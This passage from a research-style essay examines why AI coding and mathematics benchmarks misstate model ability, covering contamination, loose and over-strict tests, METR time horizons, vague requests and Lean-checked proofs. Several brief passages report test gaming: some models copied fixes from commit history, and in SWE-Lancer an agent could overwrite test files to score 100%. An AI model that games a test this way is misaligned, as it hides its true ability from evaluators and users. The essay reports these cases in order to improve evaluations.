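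Both teams started from tasks that models often failed, so their estimates provide little evidence about tests that are too easy to pass. The estimates also don't measure how many points models lost to strict tests. A strict test lowers a model's score only if it rejects a correct solution, and METR's maintainers found almost no correct solutions among the failing changes they reviewed.

OpenAI's evidence of contamination began with GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one Django task require a parameter called edit_only, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. This leaked detail let the model meet a strict test requirement that it could hardly have worked out from the issue.

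OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models for up to 15 turns about each task. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of one task's description and its exact fix when given only the task's ID. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 also recalled fixes. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model remembered, so these examples show that answers leaked but not how much the leaks raised scores.

### The replacement had similar faults

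OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. Investigator agents and a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Human engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports one case in which the instructions specified a single space but the hidden test required two.

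If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with the leading score of 80.3% must have passed about a third of the broken ones, even if it solved every sound task. Some broken tasks have tests loose enough to accept an incomplete fix. On others, the model may have guessed or remembered a requirement that the task didn't state.

A forum post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, had warned against the switch a day after OpenAI announced it. The post audited 100 random tasks with Claude's help and found many tests that barely checked the requested feature. One task's tests required an "is not one of" operator to behave like "is one of". This bug was in the project's merged code, and the project later corrected it, but the benchmark had copied the original tests.

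### How often wrong code passes

Yu and colleagues checked how often SWE-bench Verified's tests accept wrong patches, using 11,041 patches from the 30 leading agents that had passed those tests. GPT-5 wrote extra tests for code that the original tests had missed. It also wrote deliberately wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and then wrote tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the agents' patches, about 20%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

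Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks by hand and found that the new tests were too strict on 53 of them. They corrected these tests before calculating the 20% rejection rate. Leaving the 53 tasks unchanged lowers that rate to 15% and reduces the average fall in score from 14.6 points to 11.2. Some of the remaining rejections are debatable, since a maintainer might not care about a password that isn't text. Earlier studies cited in *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) found that 7.8% and 12.75% of the patches they examined were wrong but passed.

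METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. The figures above are all well below that, so loose tests probably explain only some of those rejections.

On a sample of SWE-bench Pro tasks, stronger tests lowered scores by 16.5 points on average, about as much as on Verified. The two benchmarks differ in difficulty and programming languages, but both take their tests from pull requests. Benchmarks built this way therefore seem to share the error caused by loose tests, and averaging their scores would not remove it.

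### How much leaked answers raise scores

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether remembering the projects in SWE-bench Verified helps models solve its tasks. They disguised the projects by rewording the issues, renaming files and functions, reordering the code and rewriting parts of it without changing what it did. Django's QuerySet, for example, might become LedgerSuite. Four models scored 6.0 to 14.4 points lower on the disguised tasks. Disguising tasks created after the models' release did not lower their scores, which is good evidence that the drop comes from lost familiarity and not from confusing code.

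In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) estimated the effect from published results. For each model, they looked for signs that the training data included a project, then checked whether the fix was still in the project's code at the model's training cutoff. Excluding tasks that met both conditions lowered the ten best scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11.8% of their original value, enough to reduce a score of 75% to about 66%. On tasks that take a person one to four hours, the drop was more than 20%, but the benchmark has only about 40 of those. The excluded tasks may also have been easier for other reasons, since code that survives for years could be simpler than code that developers later rewrite.

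Wu and colleagues found that the effect shrank from 42.5% for models in 2023 to 5.2% in 2025. At those rates, correcting for leaks would lower an old score of 20% to 11.5% and a new score of 75% to about 71%. Leaks would then have made progress look slower than it was, because they raised the old score more than the new one.

Chen and colleagues found a larger effect in newer models, but they removed familiarity with the whole project, not just with the fix. Whether counting such familiarity is an error depends on what the reader wants to know. Nearly half the tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from Django. A model that knows Django well is more useful to Django developers, but that knowledge helps a company with private code much less.

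Some newer models still show signs of memorisation. In *E2E-SWE* (2026), agents had to build 186 programs from specifications based on public projects. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each had 24 to 30 tasks where more than half of the 12-token sequences in their code also appeared in the original project. Eight other models had none. Differences this large could distort a ranking. To try to correct for memorisation on SWE-bench, Anthropic left problems that showed signs of it out of the headline scores for Claude Opus 4.7, according to *SWE Atlas* (2026).

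Answers can also leak through the test environment. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, removed SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because some models had copied fixes from the projects' commit history. After the firm switched to another test, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8. The new test has different tasks, so the leak may not explain the whole change.

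Some researchers also count a solution suggested in the issue as a leak. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a manual check that found such suggestions for 32.67% of successful patches. Brand and Denain disagree that this is a leak, because real bug reports often suggest a fix and many projects ask for one. They are right that a suggested fix makes the task easier but not unrealistic.

### Faults in other agent benchmarks

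Benchmarks that don't use pull requests also have grading faults. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which separates two kinds of validity. Task validity means that an agent can do the task if and only if it has the ability being measured. Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent has done the task. The pylint test lacks outcome validity because it fails correct solutions.

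Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten had weaknesses in how they reported results. These problems could cause a benchmark to misestimate agents' performance by up to 100% in relative terms.

In τ-bench, an agent handles requests from simulated customers. In the airline section, 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, and the grader checks that the booking records haven't changed. An agent that does nothing also passes this check, so it scores 38%. That entire score is error, yet it is higher than the 35% scored by an agent based on GPT-4o.

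OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer tasks, had a fault that lowered scores. Its graders find parts of a web page by their labels in the page's code. Websites had changed since the benchmark's release, which broke 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser section. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered the score of the best open-source agent by 28 points. The broken tasks were 28% of the section, so the agent would have had to complete all 13 to gain that much.

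Some of the largest errors are hypothetical. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, an agent could overwrite the test files and score 100% without doing any work, but this doesn't show that any published score was wrong.

### Which faults can be repaired

| Fault | Effect on scores | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require unstated details | Too low | Function name in pylint | State the details or relax the test |
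| Websites change after release | Too low | OSWorld | Use saved copies of the sites |
| Tests miss wrong solutions | Too high | Django password | Add tests |
| Grader rewards doing nothing | Too high | τ-bench | Require evidence of a proper refusal |
| Agent can reach the answers or tests | Too high | Commit history in SWE-bench Pro | Remove or lock the files |
| Training data contains the answers | Too high | Django fix recalled from a task ID | Use new or private tasks |

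Broken websites, rewards for doing nothing and exposed files are accidents that designers can fix without changing the benchmark's tasks. Epoch AI, for example, deletes the later commit history before it runs SWE-bench Verified. Contamination is harder to prevent when tasks come from public projects, because AI developers want recent public code in their training data.

The mismatch between issues and tests comes from how the source material was written. OpenAI notes that people wrote these issues and pull requests to work together, often through long exchanges between contributors and maintainers. The agent sees only the first message and has to guess what people settled in the discussion, as with the scikit-learn warning.

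SWE-bench Pro adds a list of requirements to each task to address this. The forum post complains that these lists often go far beyond what the tests need and include details of the original solution. Even a well-written list has a drawback, because it makes the test fairer by answering questions that a programmer would normally have to ask someone. Stricter tests have a similar drawback, because every new check requires a decision about what the code should do, and the issue may not include that decision.

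OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks specifically for benchmarks. If these tasks were kept private, they would be much less likely to leak, and the developers could make the instructions match the tests. But because the instructions would be complete, even a benchmark with no faulty tests could overstate how well a model handles unclear requests.

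## Software tasks that differ in length, messiness and instructions

Researchers have studied how task length and the completeness of instructions affect AI performance by comparing tasks of different lengths and by rewriting the same tasks with less information. Agents succeed less often on longer tasks and on messier ones. In an experiment from June 2026, two strong models solved about half as many tasks when a simulated user revealed the requirements gradually. The evidence about instructions is stronger than the evidence about length, because the experiments on instructions keep the task the same, while long tasks differ from short ones in many other ways.

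### How METR measures time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's time horizon, which is how long humans take to complete tasks at which a model succeeds half the time.

The original suite had 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single steps that take a person up to 30 seconds, such as choosing which of four files most likely contains a password. Another 97 took between a minute and 30 hours, including a nine-minute task to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. The last seven were machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. A program scored every task. Skilled people attempted most of the tasks, and METR used the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length.

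Each agent tried each task about eight times. METR then fitted a curve for each model:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. If t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability of success is σ(0) = 0.5. The fit finds the h and β that best match the model's successes and failures. Each task from a group of n similar tasks has a weight of 1/√n, so that large groups don't dominate the fit.

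Kwa and colleagues found that models' horizons at an 80% success rate were four to six times shorter than at 50%. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of an hour and an 80% horizon of 12 minutes, which makes β about 0.86. The curve then predicts success on 77% of 15-minute tasks but only 23% of four-hour tasks. A score of 77% on a benchmark of 15-minute tasks would be accurate for those tasks, but it would greatly overstate how often the model could complete half-day jobs.

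The measured horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling about every seven months. Kwa and colleagues trust this trend more than any single horizon, because a suite that happens to contain easy tasks lengthens every model's horizon, which distorts the trend less than the individual horizons.

The trend is less smooth than the doubling time suggests. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-analysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

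Length may not be what makes the long tasks hard. METR's shortest tasks are single questions and its longest include open-ended research, so longer tasks also have more steps and involve different kinds of work. On freelance projects, length does not predict success. Agents can also complete some very long tasks. According to the forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, Epoch AI reported in April 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit. The task had a clear answer, but Epoch AI believed it would take an engineer weeks.

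### Whose time counts, and the 2026 estimates

The people METR timed were skilled but new to each task. To see how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues studied a few real issues from one of METR's own code repositories. Four of the issues had times for both outside contractors and the code's maintainers, and on these the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One contractor needed 81 minutes for a fix that took a maintainer five. Three models from 2024 succeeded about as often as the contractors' times would predict, and less often than the maintainers' times would predict.

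By that conversion, a one-hour horizon corresponds to only 3 to 12 minutes of a maintainer's work. Four issues are far too few for a precise figure, but they support the view that METR's first developer trial found no speed-up partly because the developers knew their code so well.

One repository issue asked for simple comments in ten Python files. Maintainers needed less than five minutes to do this, but no model managed it in about 30 runs. Kwa and colleagues observed that contractors often didn't know the project's tools, while the models knew the tools but struggled with the wider context of the code.

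The way task length is measured can also distort the trend. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. The benchmark's task lengths are annotators' estimates, which seem too low for the easiest tasks. Four tasks labelled as taking under 15 minutes took contractors 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Weak models solve mainly easy tasks, so underestimating the length of those tasks makes the models' horizons too short and later progress look too fast.

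*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker, who remembered the estimate as about 14.5 hours, told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved it to 8 or 20. When METR (2026) expanded its suite, the newest models could do all but relatively few of the tasks, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the expanded version as nearly saturated. A METR employee wrote under the forum post that the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was beyond what the suite could measure accurately.

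Kwa and colleagues stress that a horizon applies to a particular set of tasks and a particular group of people, so a horizon of 12 hours does not mean that a model can replace a person for a day and a half. The same method gives METR's human testers a horizon of only about 1.5 hours, which METR considers too low because its payments encouraged people to guess or give up early.

Adding longer tasks is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Longer tasks might also make the suite less realistic. One commenter on the forum post argues that most jobs that take people 16 hours or more are not fully self-contained. A benchmark designer who wants a 100-hour task with complete instructions and a clear test would therefore have to choose an unusual one.

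### Sixteen kinds of messiness

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure messiness separately from length. They rated METR's tasks, apart from the single-step ones, on 16 yes-or-no factors and added up the yeses. The factors fall into four rough groups:

| Group | Factors |
|---|---|
| Goals and scoring | Comes from real life without simplification; needs some human scoring; has unstated requirements; leaves scoring rules unclear; gives no way to check an answer |
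| Environment | Has a limited resource; is hard to reset; allows irreversible mistakes; changes by itself; makes cause and effect hard to trace |
| Others | Has opponents who exploit weak play; needs real-time coordination |
| Demands on the agent | Must find new information; faces a novel situation; must modify itself or its tools; must improve its own general ability |

For example, an agent asked to train a good small language model might meet every stated target with a model that takes a minute to produce each word. Such a model would be useless, so speed is an unstated requirement that the agent has to notice.

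The tasks had an average messiness score of 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that "write a good research paper" would score between 9 and 15. METR's suite is therefore fairly clean, even though its designers wanted realistic tasks.

Among tasks of equal length, success rates were about 8 percentage points lower for each additional messiness factor. We would expect a model that succeeds on 60% of tasks with two factors to succeed on about 28% of equally long tasks with six. The relationship is loose, since messiness explains about a quarter of the variation in success that length does not. No task in the data was as messy as writing a research paper, so applying the trend to one would be guesswork.

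The 8 points may also be an overestimate. The researchers picked factors they expected to cause trouble for the models of the time, and they warn that the effect may not hold for much later models. Changes that make a task harder for people also don't always make it harder for AI. In one METR task, the agent has to find a fact in a folder of documents. METR replaced the file and folder names with meaningless ones and removed the name of the report containing the answer from the question. People's average time rose from 24 minutes to 53, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact name in the question, which differed slightly from the report's real name, and then guessed. Without a name to search for, it looked more widely.

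Messiness had no visible effect on the rate of improvement. Among tasks shorter than an hour, success rates on both the cleaner and the messier ones rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025. This is moderately good evidence that clean tasks overstate how capable AI is, but not how fast it is improving. However, even the messier tasks are much cleaner than many jobs. METR's tasks involve no other people or agents, a single mistake rarely has serious consequences, and the environment is usually static. Kwa and colleagues say that these differences cast doubt on whether the rapid improvement carries over to real work.

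They also noticed that agents rarely looked for information before they needed it. In one task, the instructions mentioned a local file that documented a programming interface. Agents typically guessed the commands first and read the file only after an error. Tasks with complete instructions don't reveal this habit, because agents have little to look for.

### What people leave out of their requests

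*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,229 task descriptions from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro with 718 opening requests from SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' sessions with coding agents. In 88% of the real requests, the developer stated the problem and added at most some loose context, such as a link, compared with 7% of the benchmark descriptions.

The true difference is probably smaller. Kim and colleagues wanted to study what people type, so they discarded more than half of the opening requests they had collected. Most of the discarded requests were text from AI models, and 523 were plans from Claude Code. But some real users have an agent write a plan and then tell it to carry out the plan, and they presumably give more detailed instructions. Many projects also keep a file of standing instructions for agents, which doesn't appear in the request.

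To measure the effect on success, Kim and colleagues chose 381 benchmark tasks whose descriptions contained every kind of information they wanted to vary. GPT-5.4 sorted the sentences by kind of information, and the researchers kept only the kinds that real requests usually contain. GPT-5.4 also rephrased the text in a casual style.

One task concerns Sphinx, the documentation generator. The original description covers the fault, the desired behaviour, steps to reproduce the fault, the software versions and some other details. The rewritten request is to fix an error about duplicate glossary terms caused by different casing, and it includes the one-line warning. The agent has to work out how the glossary should treat two spellings of "mysql".

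All seven models solved fewer tasks from the rewritten requests, with an average drop of 6.4 percentage points, or about 14% of the original score. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best of them, fell from 53.9% to 45.9%. Kim and colleagues then tested four of the models with one kind of information removed at a time. The table compares how often each kind appears with how much the success rate fell without it.

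| Information | Real requests that include it | Benchmark tasks that include it | Drop in success without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes: desired behaviour | 5.4% | 73.5% | 8.0 points |
| Bug fixes: steps to reproduce | 8.9% | 66.9% | 1.8 points for these three together |
| Bug fixes: software versions and setup | 3.3% | 25.9% | |
| Bug fixes: other details | 26.9% | 47.8% | |
| Feature requests: motivation | 8.9% | 96.1% | 3.4 points |

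Casual wording had no consistent effect when the information stayed the same. Nearly all the drop in scores on bug fixes came from leaving out what the program should do. An agent can often reproduce a fault or look up a software version, but it can't look up what the user wants. Scores fell less on feature requests, by an average of 3.7 points against 9.1 for bug fixes, because a request such as "Add a skip-checks option to the runserver command", one of the rewritten Django tasks, already describes the desired result.

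The rewritten requests changed the ranking a little. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, overtaking Qwen3.7 Plus, which costs about 2.5 times as much per task. But every model lost a similar share of its original score, between 10% and 16%, so the usual format mainly overstated how well the models performed.

The 6.4 points could overstate or understate the harm to real users. The hidden tests still accept only the behaviour in the original description, so an agent that makes a different but sensible choice fails, even though a real user might accept that choice or ask for a small change. On the other hand, agents in the SWE-bench Pro tasks still received any list of function names supplied with the task, which few users would write. The experiment also included none of the leading models of its time.

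In *Saving SWE-Bench*, Garg, Steenhoek and Huang had already rewritten benchmark tasks as user-style requests, based on patterns in developers' real interactions with agents. As Kim and colleagues point out, the rewriting changed several properties at once, so it can't show which property matters.

### What agents recover by asking

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents can ask for clarification when a request is vague. They had GPT-4o shorten all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified and told it to leave out the details an agent would need for a solution. Agents then worked from the full issue, from the short version alone, or from the short version with a simulated user who had the full issue and could answer questions.

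One of the original issues reports that Header.fromstring, a method in the astronomy library Astropy, fails on byte strings in Python 3. The short version describes a method that fails on byte input while its counterpart handles both text and binary, but omits the method's name. Claude Sonnet 4 asked which class or method failed and what input should work. The simulated user replied that the method was Header.fromstring.

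When Vijayvargiya and colleagues required agents to ask questions, every model did better than with the short version alone. Claude Sonnet 4's success rate was 89% of what it achieved with full issues. The figure was about 80% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5, 59% for DeepSeek-v2 and 54% for Llama 3.1 70B. The biggest improvement from asking was 74%, so the model that improved most had achieved at most about half of its full-issue success rate (0.89/1.74) with the short version alone.

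Agents seldom asked questions unless strongly encouraged to. When the prompt invited questions about anything unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 asked none on 44% of the shortened issues. A prompt that described questions as critical to success reduced this to 18%, and the model asked unnecessary questions on only 3% of the complete issues. Qwen 3 Coder asked nothing under any of the three prompts in this test. Its SWE-bench scores are similar to Claude Sonnet 4's, so a buyer comparing the two on that benchmark would not learn that Qwen 3 Coder almost always guesses instead of asking.

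These shortened issues are vaguer than most vague issues people write, which tend to include error messages and bits of code. The simulated user was also unusually helpful, since it answered promptly and knew which files needed changes. Both make asking the user questions look more useful than it would be in ordinary use.

Memorization may have reduced the measured effect of shortening the issue descriptions. On a task about how to interpret two-digit years, Qwen 3 Coder recalled the relevant internet standards and correctly guessed what the issue required. This could be ordinary expertise, but the issues come from famous public projects, and a model that has memorized the fix would perform almost as well with a shorter description. Missing details could hurt performance more on private code.

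### Requirements that arrive one at a time

Developers often don't give an agent everything it needs in one exchange. They look at its first attempt, object to something and add another requirement. In *SWE-INTERACT*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) simulated this with 75 tasks from three coding benchmarks. The researchers work for Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluations to AI developers.

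The simulated user begins with a vague request, then reads the agent's code and reveals the remaining requirements one by one. Raghavendra and colleagues modelled this user on the most common type in SWE-chat, a demanding senior developer who writes short, casual messages. The original benchmark's grader scores the final code. The table shows the share of tasks each model solved.

| Model | Complete instructions | Requirements revealed gradually | Change in points |
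|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% | −24.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% | −23.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% | −12.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% | −10.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.8% | −2.5 |

Missing information explains little of the drop for the two best models. A model judge found that, by the end of a session, their code addressed more than 90% of the task's goals on average. About a third of the faults in failed runs were technical mistakes, and another third were requirements that the user had mentioned earlier but the agent never implemented. Agents had to keep track of a growing list of requirements while changing code they had already written, which a single complete prompt doesn't test.

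The simulated user caused some of the failures, as about 12% of the faults involved requirements that it never mentioned. Its difficult personality mattered less. With a plainer simulated user that gave requirements when asked, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each solved 29.3% of the tasks, still far below their scores with complete instructions.

Because the study used only 75 tasks and ran the complete version once, the true drop for the best models could easily be 10 points larger or smaller. Raghavendra and colleagues also picked tasks with complex, layered requirements, so the halving shouldn't be applied to small jobs such as one-line fixes, which can't be split into instalments.

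Among the four models with cost figures, a session in which the agent received the requirements gradually also cost 2.1 to 3.5 times as much as a run with complete instructions. A benchmark with complete instructions can therefore understate the cost of the work, even when the agent eventually succeeds.

### Whether better scaffolds would close the gap

A common objection is that these tests understate what current agents can do because evaluators use basic scaffolds, while developers use polished products such as Claude Code and Codex. According to the April 2026 forum post, METR's horizons had been too low ever since those products came out, because METR tested models only in its own scaffold.

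Kwa and colleagues called their 2025 results a reasonable lower bound because they had put limited effort into elicitation. More than 80% of the successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have cost, so they had room to spend more on each attempt. Epoch AI's comparisons also showed that scaffolds still affect SWE-bench Verified scores.

However, METR had already tested Claude Code and Codex and found no significant difference from its own scaffolds. The post was corrected after a commenter pointed this out. The result surprised some readers, who noted that Terminal-Bench and Cognition report large differences between scaffolds. METR's horizon estimates are noisy enough that they could hide a modest advantage for Claude Code or Codex, so its test is stronger evidence against a large advantage than against a modest one.

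A better scaffold would narrow the gap between vague and complete requests only if it helped more with the vague ones. In the experiment with gradual requirements, GPT-5.5 ran in Codex and Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, with both complete and gradual instructions. These two models had the largest drops, so an outdated scaffold can't explain those drops.

The objection is stronger against the other two experiments. Kim and colleagues used a minimal scaffold that gives the model only a command line, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues used OpenHands, an open research framework. A product that reads a project's standing instructions might fill some of the gaps in a short request. Kim and colleagues suggest that coding tools could also ask about the desired behaviour before starting work. In their test, leaving out that information hurt results the most.

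Better scaffolds can also make benchmarks more misleading. *SWE-rebench* (2025) points out that developers often build and tune scaffolds on SWE-bench tasks. This can raise scores on well-described issues from familiar projects more than it helps a developer who types one vague sentence about private code.

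## Mathematics, where research and benchmarks share a format

An open conjecture is a complete and exact statement, and a computer can check a proof of it. If benchmark scores overstate usefulness because most real work lacks these properties, they should overstate it much less in mathematics. Events in 2026 broadly fit this prediction. GPT-6 Astra scored close to the maximum on one of the hardest mathematics benchmarks in September, and by the end of November AI had solved some of the field's most famous open problems. However, work that is easy to check is also easy to train on, so comparing mathematics with other work can't establish that format explains the difference.

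### FrontierMath and its hardest tier

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of original, unpublished problems written by mathematicians. It grew to 290 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 48 harder ones in Tier 4. Each problem asks for a definite answer, such as a number, rather than a proof. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the prompt names the type of answer required, and a program checks what the model returns. This works only if a model is very unlikely to guess the right answer. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, models can run code and search the web, because a search can turn up useful papers but not the unpublished solutions.

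| Model | Version of Tier 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Revised | 73.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Revised | 83.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Revised | 87.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Revised | 97.6% |

The scores on the revised version come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The two versions differ, so the increase from 38% to 73% may not be entirely due to better models.

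OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions, which could have given its models an advantage. But Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI had withheld. The sample is small and the result predates Astra, but it doesn't suggest that access raised the score.

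### Open problems and what Lean checks

Open problems have no known answer, unlike FrontierMath problems, whose writers already know the solution. AI began to solve well-known open problems in 2026. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) lists an AI disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May and a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July. In September, OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems.

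On 6 October, OpenAI released a broad range of further results from an internal model, which it describes in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The results are on GitHub, along with versions of proofs that a computer can check.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November, by Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, working with Claude. The hypothesis is that the important zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, all lie on a single line. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean.

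Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the definitions, axioms and earlier results. A checked proof covers every case in the theorem, so a partial solution can't pass. An incomplete bug fix can pass SWE-bench's tests because software tests try a function on only a few inputs and can miss faults that appear with others.

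Lean can't check whether the theorem in the code is the one people had in mind. Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard published four checks that an AI-written Lean proof should pass. The table is based on an account by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026).

| What could go wrong | Check on the Riemann proof |
|---|---|
| The code states a different theorem | Alpöge proved the version already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, which experts had reviewed |
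| The code doesn't compile in full | Dozens of people compiled it and got identical proof files |
| Someone has changed a definition or added an axiom | Two tools compared the theorem with a fresh copy of Mathlib's version |
| Lean itself has a bug | Independently written kernels checked the 61.6 GB proof file; one took under 28 minutes |

Only the first check depends on what people want, and mathematicians already agree on the statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which no one has yet proved. Programmers rarely start with such an agreed statement. In the scikit-learn task in SWE-bench, for example, contributors had to discuss what the fix should be before anyone could test it.

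### How often AI solves research problems

Famous proofs by AI show what it can achieve, but not how often it succeeds. Adamczewski and Bloom call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator", because companies rarely publish their failed attempts. The cost and the amount of human help are often unknown too.

Their benchmark measures how often AI systems succeed on a fixed set of 68 problems. Bloom chose these for their interest and difficulty from the 652 open problems on a website devoted to the mathematician Paul Erdős. An AI has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with no human help and a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and four other AI systems solved none.

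The tasks have much the same format as FrontierMath Tier 4, with an exact question, automatic grading and nobody to consult. Astra's score must therefore have fallen from 98% to 3% mainly because the problems are harder, and perhaps also because of the budget. Nobody who tried the Erdős problems had solved them by August 2026, whereas each Tier 4 problem had already been solved by the person who wrote it. The Tier 4 score is a very poor estimate of the share of research problems that AI can solve, because a matching format doesn't make a score valid for harder problems.

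A third test, First Proof, falls between the two. It uses research problems that mathematicians have solved but not published, and experts grade the proofs without knowing who wrote them. First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten problems for $36 in the October 2026 round. ProofCouncil, a scaffold that runs Astra alongside other models, solved nine for $1,888. With only ten problems, seven successes are compatible with a success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

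The experts also scored exposition and credit to earlier work separately from correctness. Only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations. ProofCouncil was the best system, but a third of its answers got negative average scores for exposition. METR's maintainers similarly rejected working code for its quality. Much of the gap in mathematics seems to come from the parts of a paper that Lean doesn't check.

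### Fifty calculations in theoretical physics

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could do the calculations that theoretical physicists need for their research. Experts contributed 50 unpublished problems, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. Many adapt a calculation from a recent paper, for example by moving it from five dimensions to four. The solutions are new but would not be breakthroughs.

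Many of the answers were formulas, which are hard to grade because there are many ways to write the same formula, so the organisers asked for numbers instead. One question was about the rate at which axions, hypothetical particles, turn into light inside a solid. The organisers added values for the axion's mass and other quantities so that a program could check the result.

| Agent | Correct with web search | Correct without it |
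|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 of 50 | 31 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 of 50 | 26 of 50 |

Astra's answers cost less than $3 each on average. The organisers at first thought it had got several more problems wrong, but the experts then found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answers matched the corrected ones. Strict tests in coding benchmarks can likewise make a model look worse than it is.

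The other four agents also failed the one problem that Astra failed with web search. The task is to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and the solution involves reading the prompt somewhat loosely. Chandra and colleagues kept the problem because researchers often have to work from slightly imprecise data. One problem is very little evidence, but this one was among the least precisely stated in the set.

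AI has had no breakthrough in theoretical physics to match those in mathematics, despite this near-perfect score. Chandra and colleagues note that a calculation with a checkable answer comes late in physics research. Physicists first have to build a theory, ask a good question about it, and turn that question into a calculation. In their experience, current agents are poor at switching to an easier problem when the original one proves too hard, and tend to propose new problems that physicists find uninteresting. These are impressions rather than measurements, but the contrast between the two fields is what we would expect if format matters, because mathematics has many famous problems that are already stated exactly, while physicists more often have to formulate the problem themselves.

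*PHYRD* (2026), another benchmark for theoretical physics, warns that numerical agreement alone doesn't show that an analytical argument is valid.

### The Fields medallists' objection

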